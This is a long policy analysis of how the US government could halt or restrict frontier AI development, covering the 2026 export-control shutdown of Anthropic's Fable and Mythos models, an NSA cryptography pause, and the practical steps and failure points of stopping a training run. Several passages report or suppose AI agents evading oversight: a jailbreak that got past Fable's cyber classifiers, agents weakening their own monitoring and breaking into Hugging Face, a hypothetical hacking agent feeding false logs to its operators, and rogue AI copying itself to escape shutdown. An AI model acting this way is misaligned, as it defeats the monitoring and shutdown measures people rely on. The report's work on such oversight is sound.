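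That decision depended on the meaning of a few verbs in the 2018 law, which covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product, or "otherwise manipulate" it, to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that these words imply bad intent. Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion held that to manipulate something can simply mean to control it skilfully, so the court had to consider what Anthropic did regardless of its motive. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that Congress had meant deliberate, deceptive subversion. Under the majority's reading, she objected, any contractor willing to enforce contract terms that the Pentagon dislikes becomes a security risk. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, makes much the same objection.

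The courts disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently. Under the 2010 law, the threat has to come from "an adversary", while under the 2018 law it can come from "any person". The courts also disagreed about whether Hegseth had acted within constitutional limits, and the D.C. Circuit found that he had.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court agrees, the Pentagon can keep using the 2018 law to exclude Anthropic from purchases.

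Neither designation interrupted a training run, because refusing to buy from a company does not stop its research, but the rulings help show how judges might treat a halt order. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that a model's unpredictability, together with the government's distrust of its maker, was reason enough to treat the model as a risk. Every frontier model is unpredictable in that sense, so this reasoning would help a government that wanted to halt one. Lin's ruling points the other way, because Lin asked for evidence of a specific danger, found no urgency that could excuse acting without notice, and treated officials' angry public posts as proof of their motives. A president facing a real emergency would be wise to put the technical evidence on file first and announce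 the order in neutral language.

### Could the act order a stop?

The Pentagon wanted to use the DPA to get a product. An order to stop development would avoid the worst problems with forced retraining, because the company would not have to invent or express anything. But the government would be using a production law to prevent production.

Suppose again that a company is training a model in Texas. The training run needs 100,000 chips, Title I is in force, and the president wants to stop the run for ninety days.

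A priority order would be the safest choice if the developer rents its chips from a cloud provider. The government would place a rated order for the same computing time, and the provider would have to fill that order first. This is an ordinary use of Title I, which agencies already apply to software and IT services. The developer could not sue the provider for breach of contract, because the DPA protects companies that comply. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, the order would cost about $432 million.

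If the company owns the chips and rents them to nobody, it can argue that computing time is a service it doesn't provide. It probably does sell access to its models, though, and the government could stop a training run by placing a rated order for access large enough to force the company to move chips from training to inference. A judge might reasonably ask why the government needed that much model output.

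The president could instead use the allocation power in two ways. A diversion order would assign the Texas chips to defence work, such as weapons simulations, for ninety days. A bare ban would only forbid the company from using the chips for the training run.

Government lawyers would begin with the text, which is very broad. The president may allocate facilities "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as seems necessary to promote the national defense. A rule that a cluster may do anything except one training run is arguably a condition on its use. The act's definition of national defense also includes protecting critical infrastructure, so the order would not have to involve weapons production. Stopping a model that might break into the power grid would count as protecting infrastructure. The Commerce Department's regulations already describe allocation orders that require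 a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or that prohibit the use of particular facilities.

The government has also used the DPA to stop a new technology. In October 1951 it asked the broadcaster CBS to stop making colour television sets, which had been on sale for only a few weeks, and CBS agreed. A month later the National Production Authority, which ran the Korean War controls, banned companies from making colour sets for the public. It loosened the ban in 1952 and lifted it in March 1953. The same agency had banned the construction of bowling alleys, dance halls and racetracks in 1950. These orders make it hard to argue that the government can never use the act to forbid something.

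The company's best reply is that officials imposed those bans to save resources for the war effort, not because anyone thought colour television was dangerous. Colour sets would have used materials and engineers that military electronics needed, and a new bowling alley would have used steel. Allocating something means giving it to one use instead of another, and a bare ban on the Texas run gives the chips to no one. The rest of the act supports this reading. Congress built it to compel and finance production, with priority ratings to speed up deliveries and loans to expand factories. The act even defines national defense mostly as a list of "programs", and an idle data centre contributes to none of them.

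The company could also cite the regulations, which reserve allocation for cases where supply falls short of defence needs and priority orders can't make up the difference or would badly disrupt the economy. They also call for spreading the burden fairly among suppliers, which an order aimed at one developer does not do. The Commerce Department could rewrite its regulations, but the company could still point to the history of Title II, under which Congress once gave presidents the power to take a company's equipment and then let that power lapse. Assigning an entire cluster to the government looks a lot like requisitioning it. The major questions doctrine would also help the company.

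An order covering every frontier developer would face another obstacle in the act. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government can't meet its needs any other way without serious disruption. The Congressional Research Service describes this finding as a condition on all of Title I. If so, even an order to one company would require it. Advanced chips are probably scarce enough to qualify, but the finding has to be about what the military needs, and the president's real reason for the order would be that the models are dangerous.

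Judges would notice the mismatch. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because the administration's official reason for it was "contrived". The government's position would be stronger here, because Congress exempted the DPA from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the provision under which companies normally sue. The Texas company would have to argue that the order violated the Constitution or fell completely outside the DPA. Both arguments are difficult to win, although Anthropic's First Amendment victory in California shows that the constitutional one can succeed when officials have carelessly revealed their motives.

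A diversion order would probably survive in court if the military really needed the chips and used them, but a bare ban would probably fail outside a sudden emergency. A president who had already decided to stop a training run would therefore be tempted to find a defence use for the chips. A court might allow it, particularly one that defers to the Pentagon as readily as the D.C. Circuit did in September.

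Even a lawful diversion is an odd way to slow AI down, because the chips keep running. If the government used them for weapons simulations, total AI research would fall for ninety days. But the research would continue if the government gave the chips to its own AI project, as the president does with rival companies' chips in the slower ending of *AI 2027*. The Texas company could also keep working with any chips the order didn't cover.

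Congress may make this harder. H.R. 7688 would add conditions on the use of Title I and limit control over a material in the civilian market to one year, plus a single extension of up to 180 days. The sponsors were thinking of minerals and medical supplies, and because AI changes so fast, a halt of eighteen months would still be very long.

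## The export-control order of June 2026 and the request to pause of December 2026

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released its two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department sent the company a letter saying it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either one. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut both models off for everyone. The officials used an export law, not the Defense Production Act or an emergency declaration.

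### From a phone call to a shutdown

Fable and Mythos share an underlying model. Mythos is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations to use in defending computer systems. Anthropic released Fable to the public with extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling preparation for a cyberattack. A technique that gets past such safeguards is called a jailbreak.

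Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors, found a jailbreak for Fable and reported it to the company. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* reports that Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

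At 1 p.m. on June 12, someone from the government called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", according to a company source cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The caller gave no details of the threat. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. Fable's users had lost access.

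The whole process took little more than a day, compared with the three days the FAA took to ground the 737 MAX after its second crash in 2019. Anthropic's technical staff didn't meet Commerce officials in person until June 15, three days after the models went offline, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

### How the export law works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military or intelligence uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled items, which exporters check to see whether they need a licence. BIS normally adds items by publishing a rule, often after inviting comments, and this can take months.

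BIS can act much faster with an is-informed letter, which tells one company that a named export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately and amounts to a ban until the company gets a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has sent these letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and doesn't publish them. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic would stay in force until BIS revised or rescinded it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. Wilful violations of the act can bring up to twenty years in prison and a $1 million fine, far more than under the DPA.

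If an engineer in San Francisco gives controlled technology to a Canadian colleague at the next desk, US law treats this as an export to Canada, known as a "deemed export". The rule doesn't apply to colleagues who are US citizens or permanent residents, but it covers most people on work visas. The rule meant that export law could restrict what Anthropic's own staff did in California.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the act that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military intelligence service. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military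 intelligence*, Lutnick wrote that officials feared this could happen in China, Russia or other countries of concern, but he gave no supporting facts.

### Whether using a model is an export

If a programmer in Toronto asks Fable a question, the weights stay on a server and only the answer goes to Canada, so it is far from obvious that Anthropic has exported anything.

In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) held that using ordinary cloud software remotely is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the department lacked that power.

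Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares using Fable online to having access to object code. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but excludes object code, the version a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes work out the source code from it. Someone who uses Fable online sees even less of the model's workings.

The government could reply that users can partly copy a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese developers do this. But BIS has said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

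*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a better argument, based on the regulations' definition of technology, which includes information necessary for developing or using a controlled item. An answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might therefore itself be a controlled export. This theory would let the government restrict dangerous answers, but Lutnick had restricted all answers, including harmless ones such as help with a cover letter. To justify that, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably separate dangerous requests from the rest.

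The order's worldwide scope is another weakness. The regulation on military intelligence applies to particular countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick used it to require a licence for users in Britain and Canada too. Mayer Brown found no precedent for this.

The government had a much stronger case for controlling the weights, because they are the technology itself and giving a foreign employee access to them is probably a deemed export. If a court had upheld only this part of the order, Fable could have returned to the public while Anthropic's foreign researchers remained barred from accessing the weights.

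### Disputed evidence and little review

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, gave the administration's side. He said that the jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable, and that officials had imposed the controls reluctantly after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He also denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon's February dispute with the company, according to Fortune (2026). Hegseth made that denial harder to believe by publicly celebrating the order.

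Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had received only verbal evidence, and understood that the technique was to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It described the flaws it had seen as minor and already known. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop practically all new releases, because no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

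Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. The company concedes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Fable had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the shutdown kept very little from attackers, who could have used Kimi instead.

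Officials could not easily have established this in a day. But the government had worked with Anthropic for weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards, so it had people who could have judged the report. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick who had made the technical assessment and whether other models had the same abilities. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), also asked whether the department had followed the act's consultation and public-notice procedure for emerging technologies, and what would have to happen for the controls to end.

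A week after the order, the government had still given no official explanation. The public knew about the order only because Anthropic had announced it and Bloomberg had published the letter. If the letter had concerned a model used only inside the company, customers would not have noticed any loss of access.

Anthropic complied and negotiated instead of suing. A lawsuit would have been difficult, because Congress exempted the export control act, like the DPA, from the provisions under which companies normally challenge an agency's decision. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, did sue. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the department's powers. The government lifted the controls a week later. Courts usually dismiss a case after the challenged order is lifted, although they sometimes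 make an exception for short-lived orders that the government is likely to repeat against the same party.

Anthropic said in its statement that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days earlier, Amodei had published an essay proposing such a power, based on outside assessments and with protection against political favouritism. Both the statement and the essay described a power that covers only deployment.

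### The release to trusted partners

Lutnick partly reversed the order on June 26. Anthropic could again supply Mythos to more than 100 American companies and agencies on an approved list, and foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic could use it, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable stayed offline, so the version with fewer safeguards returned first, which makes sense if officials trusted the approved users more than the safeguards.

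Frenkel and Swanson report that Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, writing that Anthropic had acted "in close coordination with the US government" to address the risks. Fable became available again the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests.

The company also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models, along with technical staff and computing power, and to report serious jailbreaks quickly. The administration's executive order of June 2 had asked the industry for such cooperation voluntarily and gave the government no way to stop a release, as The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) points out. After June 12, developers had good reason to cooperate. Anthropic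 was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the risk of another shutdown threatened those plans.

Foreign governments had less influence. The European Commission, which had recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models, lost it overnight. Toner, an expert quoted in The Irish Times, called export control "very poorly suited" to the government's aim, because allies were supposed to be using these models for cyber defence.

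### Whether the order slowed development

The order applied to two finished models. Anthropic could continue training their successors and using its older models, and the order did not prevent its American staff from using Mythos for research.

It did restrict internal use, however, because foreign employees needed a licence to use Mythos until June 26 and Fable until June 30. The two share an underlying model, so it is unclear what the extra four days meant for someone working with the weights. Rozenshtein warned that controls on the weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Dean Ball suggested that people who fear AI could destroy humanity might welcome the order because it could slow development (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

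Any slowdown was probably small, because METR's estimate of a doubled pace covers a period that included those weeks.

The same kind of letter would not stop the imaginary training run in Texas. If four in ten of the company's researchers were foreign nationals without permanent residence, they could no longer handle the half-trained weights, but their colleagues would keep working and the chips would keep running. The company would have no reason to exclude everyone, as Anthropic did with its customers, because an employer has to check its employees' right to work and can find out who needs a licence. If AI did most of the research, losing the foreign staff would matter even less.

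Export controls also depend on the company keeping control of the model. The R Street Institute argues that they work only where physical chokepoints exist. In June, Anthropic's control over access to its models served much the same purpose as a physical chokepoint.

### The request to pause cryptography research

In the autumn of 2026 the government asked for a halt to research on mathematics that could help break encryption, apparently without using any legal power. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's main code-breaking agency, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on this mathematics. The companies hadn't broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

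On December 3, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Any further work was to go to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

Two days later the companies published a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) in which they neither announced a pause nor mentioned the request. They confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had reported them to the government. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings and were not publishing their methods. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing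 legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

One commitment in the statement comes close to a pause anyway. The companies are adding safeguards to their internal models, as well as their commercial ones, to stop them from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Researchers can't do much of this research with a model that refuses to work on such attacks.

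Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report published on December 7, cites two people who said that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request. One of them said that Anthropic had been waiting since October and that Google's work had effectively stopped in November. A day earlier, VandeHei had found it unclear whether every company had complied. The Reuters account relies on anonymous sources, and neither Anthropic nor Google responded to its questions.

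If that account is right, the NSA's request affected research more directly than the June order, because it applied to work inside the companies, whatever the nationality of the staff. It was also harder to challenge, because the NSA had published no order that a customer could take to court and no conditions for ending the pause. The companies may have agreed partly because they knew what had happened to Anthropic in June, but they also had their own reasons. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the government was right to decide how companies handle code-breaking research.

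But the pause was narrow. Nobody reported that the companies had stopped training general-purpose models, and a model that gets better at mathematics will probably get better at breaking codes. A long pause could make that improvement harder to notice. In their joint statement, the companies say they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release to learn what the models can do and to give defenders time to act.

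The NSA is considering stricter rules, according to Geo News. Researchers doing sensitive cryptography work with AI would need US security clearances, the agency would see significant findings first, and commercial users would face limits on searching for weaknesses. Some foreign cryptographers fear that the government will classify their work and bar them from seeing it. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, expects the effort to fail because foreign companies can do the same research. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind.

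Reuters could not establish whether these rules would be binding or who would enforce them. If a company refused to follow them, another is-informed letter would be an obvious response. The Commerce Department's control list already covers technology for developing code-breaking tools, so sharing a new method with a foreign colleague might well be a deemed export. Export law fits that case better than it fits a customer's conversation with Fable. But export rules generally exclude research that scientists intend to publish, and an order not to publish would revive the 1990s First Amendment dispute over encryption. American researchers could also continue the work among themselves, because sharing a method with another American in the United States is not an export.

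## Whether an ordered stop could be carried out

Anthropic switched Fable off within five hours of receiving Lutnick's letter in June. That was close to the easiest case, because the company was withdrawing a product it controlled and had decided to obey. To stop a whole project, officials would first have to know about it and find its computers. They would then have to reach the people who control those computers, secure the weights and make sure nobody resumed the work elsewhere. The times below are rough estimates for a large project in the United States.

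| Step | Who acts | How long it takes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the danger | The developer's staff and monitoring software, outside testers | Minutes for an alarm, weeks for a judgement about acceleration | The evidence never leaves the company |
| Find the sites | The developer, cloud providers, chip sellers | Hours with the company's records, months without | The company leaves a site off the list |
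| Serve the order | The agency that issues it | Hours | The recipient goes to court, or doesn't control the machines |
| Stop the job | The developer's engineers or the cloud operator | Minutes | The software restarts the job automatically |
| Save a checkpoint | The same engineers | Minutes | Someone cuts the power first |
| Secure the weights | The developer's security team and inspectors | Hours for known copies | A copy has already left |
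| Cut the power | The site operator or the electricity company | Minutes, once someone has the authority | Generators keep the site running |
| Check for resumed work | Inspectors and cloud providers | Days at first, then as long as the halt lasts | The work continues as small jobs elsewhere |

### Detecting the project and finding its sites

Even with Anthropic's help, METR needed eleven weeks inside the company to estimate how fast its models were improving. If a model starts breaking into other computers, people have to respond much faster, so developers use software to watch their AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own). At OpenAI, an AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*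 (2026). OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

In a risk report on its earlier model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it tested its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten tests and caught only eight every time. Some AI agents have also weakened their own monitoring.

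An alarm inside a company does little to help the government unless officials hear about it and understand it. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no agreement on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that loss of control will most likely emerge gradually. If so, officials may struggle to tell when the emergency began.

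The biggest sites are easy to find. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks them using satellite images, building permits and other public sources, as described in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The largest in its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* is the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego uses on average.

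But an inventory made from outside misses most of the world's AI chips. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 60 or so large sites Epoch AI had tracked by July, some still under construction, accounted for only about 27% of deployed AI computing power. Officials would do better to demand the developer's records and its cloud providers' bills. A developer that wanted to hide a site could rent it through another company, and sites abroad raise other problems.

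### Stopping the job

A stop order has to reach whoever can switch the machines off. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji point out in *AI Kill Switches*, a guide from a Georgetown University research centre, that this may not be the developer. For example, Anthropic uses the Colossus 1 data centre, but SpaceXAI owns it, according to Epoch AI. To stop Anthropic's work there, officials would probably need to serve the order on both companies. The same power to disconnect machines can apply to one chip or the entire data centre, so officials would also need to choose the least disruptive measure that would work and decide how to verify it.

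Once an engineer with the right access agrees, stopping a training run takes minutes. The chips in a large run each do part of every step and then exchange results, so the whole run stalls if a few stop working. But chips fail often, and training software usually restarts the run on spare ones. Unplugging a few racks might therefore only interrupt the run, so the engineer has to cancel the job in the program that assigns work to the cluster.

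Before stopping a training run, an engineer would normally save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the records the software needs to resume. For a model with a trillion weights, the checkpoint might be 14 terabytes. A storage system that writes 100 gigabytes a second would save it in under three minutes.

Officials have good reasons to keep a dangerous model, even if they might prefer to destroy it. Investigators need the evidence, and a company has less reason to fight a shutdown order if it can resume work should the order prove mistaken. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a U.S. House bill from July 2026, would require a company under such an order to preserve the weights and operating records, notify users and confirm that it had complied. The bill would also require companies to have the means to stop inference and cut off users, but it does not mention training.

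Winding a site down over several minutes is also better than stopping everything at once. *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers* (Malik, 2026) reports that rapid swings in power demand are already wearing out batteries, generators and cooling systems at AI data centres.

### What each day of delay adds

A cluster of 100,000 chips would take about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's reporting rule. This assumes that each chip can do 10^15 operations a second but spends much of its time waiting for data, so the cluster runs at 40% of its capacity, or 4×10^19 operations a second. Each day of delay in stopping the run lets the company complete about 3.5×10^24 more operations, or 3.5% of the total. If the chips keep working during a two-week legal dispute, the company completes almost half the run in that time.

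The largest sites are now much faster than that. Epoch AI measures their computing power in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that does roughly 10^15 operations a second. In late October, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* raised its estimate for OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, in Texas, to 764,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the New Mexico site will reach about 5.1 million by the end of 2028.

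| Site | Useful operations a second | Time for a run of 10^26 | Added by a day's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | 4×10^19 | 29 days | 3.5×10^24 |
| Stargate Abilene, October 2026 | 3.1×10^20 | 3.8 days | 2.6×10^25 |
| Stargate New Mexico, projected for late 2028 | 2.0×10^21 | 14 hours | 1.8×10^26 |

At Abilene's speed, a developer could complete more than three training runs during two weeks in court. This somewhat overstates the problem, because developers usually divide a large site among several jobs. A developer with that much hardware might also plan a run ten times as large, which would take 38 days at Abilene. But the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and court procedure has not sped up at that rate.

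An order to stop training may arrive after the training has finished. Officials would then need to stop inference, especially the company's internal use of the new model. If the order covered only the training run, the company could comply fully and still use the model.

### Cutting the power

If the developer and the site operator both refuse, officials could try to cut off the electricity. In the Brown University white paper *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) list this as the last of six escalating responses. The first five are detection, voluntary disconnection from the network, shutdown by the developer, shutdown by the site operator, and compelled disconnection from the internet. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly.

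In one example, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented space at a shared data centre. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and feeds the firm false logs so that the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The model's developer can't stop it, because the licence gives the developer no control over the adapted copy. The data-centre operator could, but might want a court order first. To disconnect the site from the internet, officials would have to reach every company that provides a connection, and the agent could carry on if they missed a single line.

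Cutting a data centre's grid connection might not stop it either. Data centres have batteries that supply power until their generators start, and many store enough diesel for a day or more. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running. The switch to backup power is automatic. In July 2024, after a fault on a power line in northern Virginia, about 60 data centres switched at almost the same time. Some AI sites also generate their own electricity from gas, so the electricity company can cut off much less of their supply.

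Someone would have to go inside and switch off the equipment. If an agent was committing crimes, prosecutors could ask a judge for a warrant to seize the servers, and judges can sign warrants within hours. That would not help against the company in Texas, which is breaking no law. But a company is easier to pressure than a rogue agent, because it has a known address, a bank account and executives who don't want to go to prison.

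Engineers could install remote shutdown equipment in advance. Campaigners in Britain have proposed this, but the UK government rejected calls for a kill switch in September, according to Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026). The equipment would be a target for hackers, so it would need very good protection.

All this assumes that the model stays where it is. Colgan and colleagues concede that shutting off the power is unlikely to stop an agent that can copy itself to new machines faster than officials can find it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND paper, examined three desperate measures that the United States might take alone against a rogue AI that had already spread around the world, and found none of them reliable. One was to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude so that the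 electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, ordinary buildings would shield many of the computers, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack. The other two were shutting down the internet and releasing specialised AI to hunt the rogue one.

### What a stop leaves behind

Suppose a company obeys an order to stop a training run halfway through. It still has the half-trained weights, the finished weights of earlier models, the training code and the results of all its experiments. Its researchers still know which ideas worked. If the government lifts the order after ninety days, they can load the checkpoint and continue from the same step.

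The weights are the most urgent item to secure. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fit on a portable drive. A connection carrying ten gigabits a second would move them in under half an hour. The security team would have to block outgoing transfers, withdraw most employees' access and list every backup, ideally before news of the order got around the company. They might not know about copies that someone had already stolen. (Developers could in principle make models that run only on particular chips, but this technology is still immature.)

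Officials can restrict access to a project's files, but the staff will still remember what they learned. California does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, so a researcher whose project had stopped could start work at another developer the following week. The researcher could not lawfully bring trade secrets, but could bring general experience of what works, which is very valuable in this field.

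AI research can also continue without any large training run. An experiment of 10^22 operations would occupy 1,000 of the example's chips for about seven hours and need little more than a megawatt, which an ordinary commercial data centre can supply. Ten thousand such experiments use as much computation as the whole run of 10^26 operations, but each is far too small to be covered by a rule with that threshold.

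A cloud provider can hardly overlook a large training run, because it ties up tens of thousands of closely connected chips for days or weeks. Small experiments don't need to communicate with one another, so a developer could spread them across many sites and accounts, where they would look much like the work of a university or a drug company. If AI agents write the code and design the experiments, much of the remaining computation is inference, which looks like serving customers. Colgan and colleagues similarly argue that the sites that could run a rogue agent are smaller, more numerous and harder to see than training sites.

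Small experiments can't entirely replace large runs, because some methods that work on small models fail on large ones. But during a ninety-day stop, a developer's researchers could find many methods worth testing at scale through small experiments. If one of those methods halved the computation a model needed, the developer would finish its next run in half the time.

### Checking that the work has stopped

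If an order stops all computing at a site, compliance is fairly simple to check. A data centre that has been drawing 600 megawatts will draw far less once the chips are idle, and the electricity company can see the difference on its meters. But if the order forbids one training run and lets the company keep serving customers, power readings are of little use because the chips are busy either way. Inspectors then have to find out what the chips are doing.

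Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the Department of Homeland Security would verify a shutdown through audits, operating data, on-site inspection or other forensic work. Inspectors could compare the cluster's job records with its power use, look for new checkpoints in storage, and ask cloud providers whether the company had opened other accounts. They would also want to interview employees, who are more likely to know about a hidden project than any instrument is to detect one. The inspectors would need to understand the system well enough to notice altered records, and most people with that knowledge already work for AI companies.

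*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), listed 35 measures for carrying out a halt and graded how ready the technology was for each. The researchers favour building the capacity for a worldwide halt. Fifteen measures faced no technical hurdle, including tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and protecting whistleblowers. Twelve needed significant work. The other eight, such as chips that report their own location or enforce limits on their use, had no working prototypes. The grades are preliminary estimates from July 2025, so some may be out of date.

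The easy measures show where the chips are and whether they are running, but are much less useful for showing what they compute. Better chips could help with that. CNAS proposed in 2024 that advanced chips should run only with a valid authorisation, so that officials could stop them by letting it expire. Versions of this technology exist, according to Axios, but would need strengthening against determined attempts to bypass them. Even then, the millions of chips already in data centres would keep working without authorisation.

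For research done in small computing jobs, Barnett and colleagues suggest monitoring researchers' computers, tracking where key people work, and training models to refuse to help with AI research. Training models to refuse is technically the easiest, but a developer under a halt order holds the weights and could train the refusal out. The other two involve a level of surveillance that few democracies accept in peacetime. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, an earlier paper from the same institute, uses the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means of halting AI on demand, and argues that even people who doubt a halt will be necessary should want to be able to impose one. This argument is persuasive for chip records and inspections, which cost little, but less persuasive for surveillance of researchers.

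### Services that depend on the model

A halt that includes inference also stops whatever customers have built on the model. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study of American infrastructure (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), says AI is becoming essential to managing the electricity grid, transport safety and communications networks. It compares this to the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet and took on security problems that they still struggle with. As AI replaces workers, fewer people are left who could take over by hand, so switching it off becomes harder and more expensive every year. Data centres also depend on the grid that AI increasingly helps to run.

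The harm from a stop depends heavily on how much it covers. In June, Fable's users could switch to Anthropic's older models, which the order did not affect. If officials had cut power to the data centres that served all of Anthropic's models, those users would have lost the older models too. Dependence on a developer's models could also make a government reluctant to act, since a developer whose models help run hospitals and power stations is much harder to shut down than one that sells a chatbot.

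The usual remedy is a fallback, meaning an older model, simpler software or a manual procedure that takes over when the main model stops. The House bill would require the Department of Homeland Security to consider requiring companies to be able to move customers to a backup system or an earlier version, and to slow a model down before shutting it off. The fallback has to run on different hardware, or cutting the power will stop both. It also has to be safe. If officials halt a model because it has been deceiving its operators, they will want to know whether the older model did the same.

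Customers need to test the fallback before they depend on it. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patient records may find that the older version leaves out allergies or returns the summary in a format its software can't read. American hospitals already test their emergency generators every month, and they could practise working without the model in the same way. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) also advises organisations to plan for a shutdown.

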